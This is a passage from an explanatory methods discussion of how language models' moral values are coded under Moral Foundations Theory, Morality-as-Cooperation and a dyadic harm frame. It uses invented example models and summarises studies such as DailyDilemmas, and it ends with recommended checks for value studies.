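These descriptions predict different advice in other cases. Suppose the user owes the money to a friend and could use it to keep a neighbour's children in their home. A model that puts care or vulnerability first should still advise helping the children, but putting family first gives no reason to. If the user's well-paid sister wants the money for a new car, only a model that puts family first should advise giving it to her. Researchers can find out which description fits by asking both questions, but not by recoding the original answer.

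Because the brother is a relative, a MAC coder might also code the debt as "family". An MFT coder might code it as "loyalty", since one of the MFQ's loyalty items is about standing by family members even when they have done something wrong. Before comparing results across schemes, the researcher has to decide how the categories correspond.

### How the categories correspond

| Consideration | MFT | MAC | Patient in the dyadic frame |
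|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a stranger | Care | None | The stranger |
| Needs of relatives | Care, loyalty or none | Family | The relative |
| Repaying a debt or favour | Fairness | Reciprocity | The lender, if the text mentions a loss |
| Equal division | Fairness | Fairness | Whoever gets too little |
| Respect for property | Fairness or none | Property | The owner |
| Standing by one's group | Loyalty | Group | The group or its members |
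| Obeying superiors | Authority | Deference | Often none |
| Courage | None | Heroism | Often none |
| Purity | Sanctity | None | A body, a soul, the dead, or none |

The second row is the most disputed. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the care foundation as having evolved to protect vulnerable kin, which would justify coding a child's needs as care. *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* (van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, 2024) instead interprets MFT as placing family values under loyalty and reciprocity under fairness. Fu and Rizoiu list kin altruism, heroism and property rights as kinds of morality that MFT lacks. A coder could cite each paper to support a different label.

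In an invented example, two models each give 100 reasons for their advice. The researcher codes appeals to relatives' needs as care, and appeals to repayment, equal division or property as fairness.

| Reason | Model A | Model B | MFT label | MAC label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to strangers | 40 | 10 | Care | None |
| Needs of relatives | 5 | 35 | Care | Family |
| Repaying debts and favours | 10 | 25 | Fairness | Reciprocity |
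| Equal division | 20 | 5 | Fairness | Fairness |
| Respect for property | 5 | 5 | Fairness | Property |
| Standing by one's group | 10 | 10 | Loyalty | Group |
| Deference | 10 | 10 | Authority | Deference |

Model A's answers are mostly about strangers and equal shares, while Model B's are mostly about relatives and debts. But under MFT, both models score 45 for care, 35 for fairness, 10 for loyalty and 10 for authority, so a researcher would report that they have the same values. Someone who relied on Model B for advice about giving to charity would quickly notice the difference.

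Much of the difference between the models is visible in the MAC labels. Model B scores 35 for family, compared with 5 for Model A, and 5 for fairness, compared with 20 for Model A. But 40 of Model A's reasons have no MAC category, compared with 10 of Model B's, so the scheme leaves out Model A's most common consideration.

Leaving out the uncoded reasons would also distort the other figures. Deference appears 10 times in each model's answers, which is 17% of the coded reasons for Model A (10 of 60) and 11% for Model B (10 of 90). Model A would seem more deferential only because the scheme has no category for the concern about strangers in Model A's answers.

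The dyadic frame would show the difference in its list of patients, which would include many strangers for Model A and many relatives for Model B. It would work less well for the 20 appeals to group and superiors, because the text may not mention anyone who suffers.

In other cases MFT is more informative. Suppose Models C and D give the same 80 reasons, all covered by MAC, and Model C adds 20 appeals to purity. Under MFT, Model C gets 20 sanctity labels and Model D gets none. MAC has no category for purity, so a MAC profile that leaves out uncoded reasons is identical for the two models.

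According to the dyadic theory, all 20 appeals express perceived harm, but the frame records only what the text states. "That film will corrupt you" names "you" as the patient, and "it wrongs the dead" names the dead. For "it is degrading, even if nobody is hurt", the coder has to write "denied". The frame would therefore show that Model C differs from Model D, but it would spread the difference over several entries that a reader might not realize are related.

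### Is the model still liberal?

The claim that language models lean liberal, which Kirgis's comparison with Americans supports, depends largely on the division between individualizing and binding foundations. The invented Models A and B show how easily recoding can undermine such a claim. The table gives the share of each model's reasons that count as binding under three defensible ways of coding relatives' needs.

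| Relatives' needs coded as | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 20% |
| Loyalty | 25% | 55% |
| Nothing, and left out of the total | 21% | 31% |

Model B looks exactly as liberal as Model A under one rule and much more conservative under another.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested how MAC's own categories relate to politics. They analysed surveys of 518 Americans, 552 Danes and about 350 students in the Netherlands, and used a further 1,337 Reddit users as a check. Participants answered the MAC questionnaire and several questions about social and economic policy. The researchers expected fairness to go with left-wing views and the other six values with conservative ones.

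A value passed the researchers' test only if its correlation with conservatism was at least 0.1 in the expected direction in every main sample and on every measure. Only deference passed, with evidence about seven times stronger for the hypothesis than against it. Among the Reddit users, who answered a different set of questions about morality, that ratio was just below the researchers' minimum of three.

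They then averaged the correlations over the three main samples, which is more informative. **Bold figures** differ reliably from zero.

| MAC value | Nearest foundation | Social conservatism | Economic conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Authority | **0.58** | 0.25 |
| Heroism | None | **0.49** | 0.16 |
| Family | Care, loyalty or none | **0.45** | 0.14 |
| Reciprocity | Fairness | 0.29 | 0.04 |
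| Group | Loyalty | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Property | Fairness or none | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fairness | Fairness | −0.16 | **−0.58** |

The authority part of the liberal reading is the best supported. People who value deference tend to be socially conservative whichever theory the questions come from, so a model that gives deference little weight resembles liberals in that respect.

Group loyalty, by contrast, had no reliable link with either kind of conservatism, perhaps because the MAC questionnaire leaves out loyalty to one's country. The plausible range for social conservatism runs from −0.18 to 0.50, so a moderate link remains possible. Low loyalty is one of the most repeated findings about language models, but on this evidence it reveals little about their politics unless the questions are about patriotism.

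The fairness part depends on whether the model's answers concern fair division or reciprocity. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that, among people who valued reciprocity equally, those who cared more about fair division were less socially conservative (a partial correlation of −0.72). Among people who valued fair division equally, those who cared more about reciprocity were more conservative (0.78). These figures are much larger than the simple correlations in the table, which often happens when two scores are closely related. The contrast also didn't hold up among the Reddit users. Still, it suggests that an MFT coder who counts both as fairness may be combining two concerns with opposite political leanings.

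The whole study calls for some caution because the statistical models fitted poorly, some of the measures of conservatism were unreliable, and the researchers hadn't planned the averaging in advance. Curry, MAC's main proponent, also co-wrote the study. The correlations are therefore better for deciding which parts of a "liberal" profile to question than for calculating a model's politics from its MAC scores. They also don't cover care for strangers or sanctity, because MAC has no category for either.

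A researcher who accepted the dyadic account would ask whom the model's answers present as vulnerable. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies in which assumptions about vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. According to Chicago Booth, their clusters of possible victims include the Powerful, such as corporate leaders and state troopers, and the Divine, such as God and holy texts.

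The political difference is mostly one of degree. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, both sides see marginalized groups and the environment as most at risk, but liberals see a much larger gap between them and everyone else. One could measure this in a language model as

gap = (average vulnerability of the Environment and the Othered) − (average vulnerability of the Powerful and the Divine)

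Suppose one chatbot rates the vulnerability of refugees and coral reefs at 9 out of 10 and that of state troopers and holy texts at 3, a gap of 6. Another gives the first pair 9 and the second 8, a gap of 1. The second chatbot rates vulnerability higher overall and will probably write more about care, which an MFT coder might take as a sign of liberal values. The vulnerability measure would place it closer to conservatives because its gap is smaller. This case is plausible because companies train chatbots to warn about harm to almost anyone.

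Ratings like these would still show only what a model states when asked, so the researcher should also vary the victim of a single act, as in the proposed test with made-up verbs.

### One set of choices under five frameworks

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) interprets one set of model choices through five frameworks, including MFT but not MAC or the dyadic account. The dataset has 1,360 everyday dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike when a friend has cooked it for you.

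GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas in several steps. Starting from a short description of an everyday action, it composed a dilemma, imagined a bad outcome for each option, listed everyone affected, and named the values at stake for each of them. From over 50,000 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues kept the 301 values that appeared in at least 100, then sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics. They matched the values to the categories of each framework and scored each model roughly as follows:

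preference = (times the model chose the side with the value − times it chose against it) / (all times the value was at stake)

A score of 10% therefore means that the model took the value's side in 55% of cases and went against it in 45%.

Chiu and colleagues tested six models, and their main results concern GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. Newer models have since replaced all six.

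| Framework | What the models had in common | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Favoured self-expression over survival | Claude and Mixtral went against secular-rational values slightly more often than not |
| MFT | Similar on care, authority and purity | Claude and Mixtral averaged −1.9% on fairness, 9.5 points below the others |
| Maslow's needs | Tended to neglect safety | GPT-4-turbo and Llama put more weight on self-esteem and on love and belonging |
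| Aristotle's virtues | Tended to neglect ambition and friendliness | Claude and Mixtral averaged −7.9% on truthfulness, the others 9.4% |
| Plutchik's emotions | Favoured joy over optimism and gave fear little weight | GPT-4-turbo and Llama put slightly more weight on trust |

In all five rows, Claude and Mixtral are on one side and GPT-4-turbo and Llama on the other, but the interpretation of this split changes with the framework. A researcher who used only MFT would report a difference over fairness, and one who used only Aristotle's virtues would report a larger difference over truthfulness. MFT has no category for honesty, so the fairness difference may partly reflect a difference over honesty.

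Agreement between the frameworks is also weaker evidence than agreement between five separate studies would be, because all five mappings start from the same choices and the same GPT-4 labels. Mixtral's results are incomplete because it answered only 75% of the dilemmas, even when instructed to pick an option.

Chiu and colleagues report in their abstract that the models put care before loyalty. That ranking compares two categories, but they advise readers of their charts to compare models within one category, because GPT-4 generated some values much more often than others. Among the values matched to MFT, 35% fell under fairness and few under purity.

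Under these labels, a model gets credit for many values that may not have influenced its choice. In the dinner dilemma, GPT-4 wrote that eating the dish leads to food poisoning, so choosing to eat it counts as favouring care, self-sacrifice and respect for the friend's effort, and also the professionalism of the health workers who treat you. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma from the dataset about whether someone called Emma should disclose her health status. A model that recommends disclosure gets credit for honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love. The 301 values also include "deception", "exploitation" and "girlfriend".

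*Growth First, Care Second?* uses a narrower rule for everyday dilemmas, with a prompt that limits each option to its most dominant value. Under that rule, the dinner dilemma might be coded as courtesy against honesty, and the coding would leave out the health workers. The result is easier to interpret but omits any second motive. Two studies could therefore produce quite different profiles from the same choices, even before either had picked a framework.

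The value labels given to medical decisions can vary with who assigns them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) infers how much weight models give to autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice from the clinical options they choose. Physicians who couldn't see the original labels judged 400 pairings of an option with a value. A majority confirmed the original label in 55% of cases and chose a different one in 9.5%. In the remaining third or so, no label won a majority. Most disagreements were about whether the value was at stake, not whether the option served or harmed it.

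The same study removed some labels at random and recalculated the value rankings from the unchanged decisions. With 5% of the labels removed, the average tau between the new and original rankings was 0.79, so about one pair of values in ten had changed places. With 30% removed, tau fell to 0.55, and more than one pair in five had changed places. A small gap between first and second place in such a ranking is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

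### Checks for a study of model values

A study should report how much text it couldn't code, separately for each model and for any human comparison group, because these amounts can differ greatly. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) uses Schwartz's ten basic values to compare the morals that people and language models drew from stories. When GPT-4o did the coding, 35.9% of the human morals fitted none of the values, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. Comparing only the coded morals would therefore leave out more than a third of the human morals but very few of the models'.

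The results also depend on the coder. With Gemini, the uncoded shares were 4.8% and 0.1%. Human morals were still harder to code, but the gap shrank from 33 percentage points with GPT-4o to under 5. Gemini may have identified values that GPT-4o missed, or it may have applied labels more readily. A researcher can check by reading a sample of the texts that only one model coded. Reading the uncoded texts can also reveal a category the scheme lacks, such as harm to strangers in MAC.

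The study should also publish its mapping, the rule that assigns each kind of reason to a category. Publishing the reasons themselves is even better, because researchers can later recode "the user's child needs the money" but not the label "care". They should settle the mapping before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to move relatives' needs to whichever category gives the neater result. Where two mappings are equally defensible, they can report both, as in the table of binding shares for Models A and B. If the conclusion holds under only one, they should say which.

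Finally, the researcher should repeat the main result under a second scheme. Chen and colleagues have made this fairly easy with MoVa, a prompt that can apply MFT, MAC, Schwartz's values or Gert's rules to the same text. They suspect that some frameworks are popular partly because they have readily available labeled data and tools, which is a poor reason to rely on one alone. The dyadic frame has no comparable tool, but two people could code a few hundred answers by hand.

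Recoding can test a result only if the result can be stated in the second scheme's terms. A researcher can use both MFT and MAC to test the claim that a model gives little weight to deference, because both schemes cover deference. MAC has no equivalent of sanctity, so a MAC profile is no evidence for or against the claim that a model gives little weight to sanctity. The dyadic frame would be a better second scheme for that claim, provided the coder records acts that the text condemns while denying that anyone suffers.

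The two codings should also be as independent as possible. If the same language model applies both schemes, it may misread the same sentence twice. The foundation labels shouldn't come from CHARM, because it uses cooperation scores. It is safer to use different coders for the two schemes and have people check a sample of both. When the two codings lead to different conclusions about a model, the researcher can return to the answers and design a new question that separates the two descriptions, as with the neighbour's children and the sister's car.
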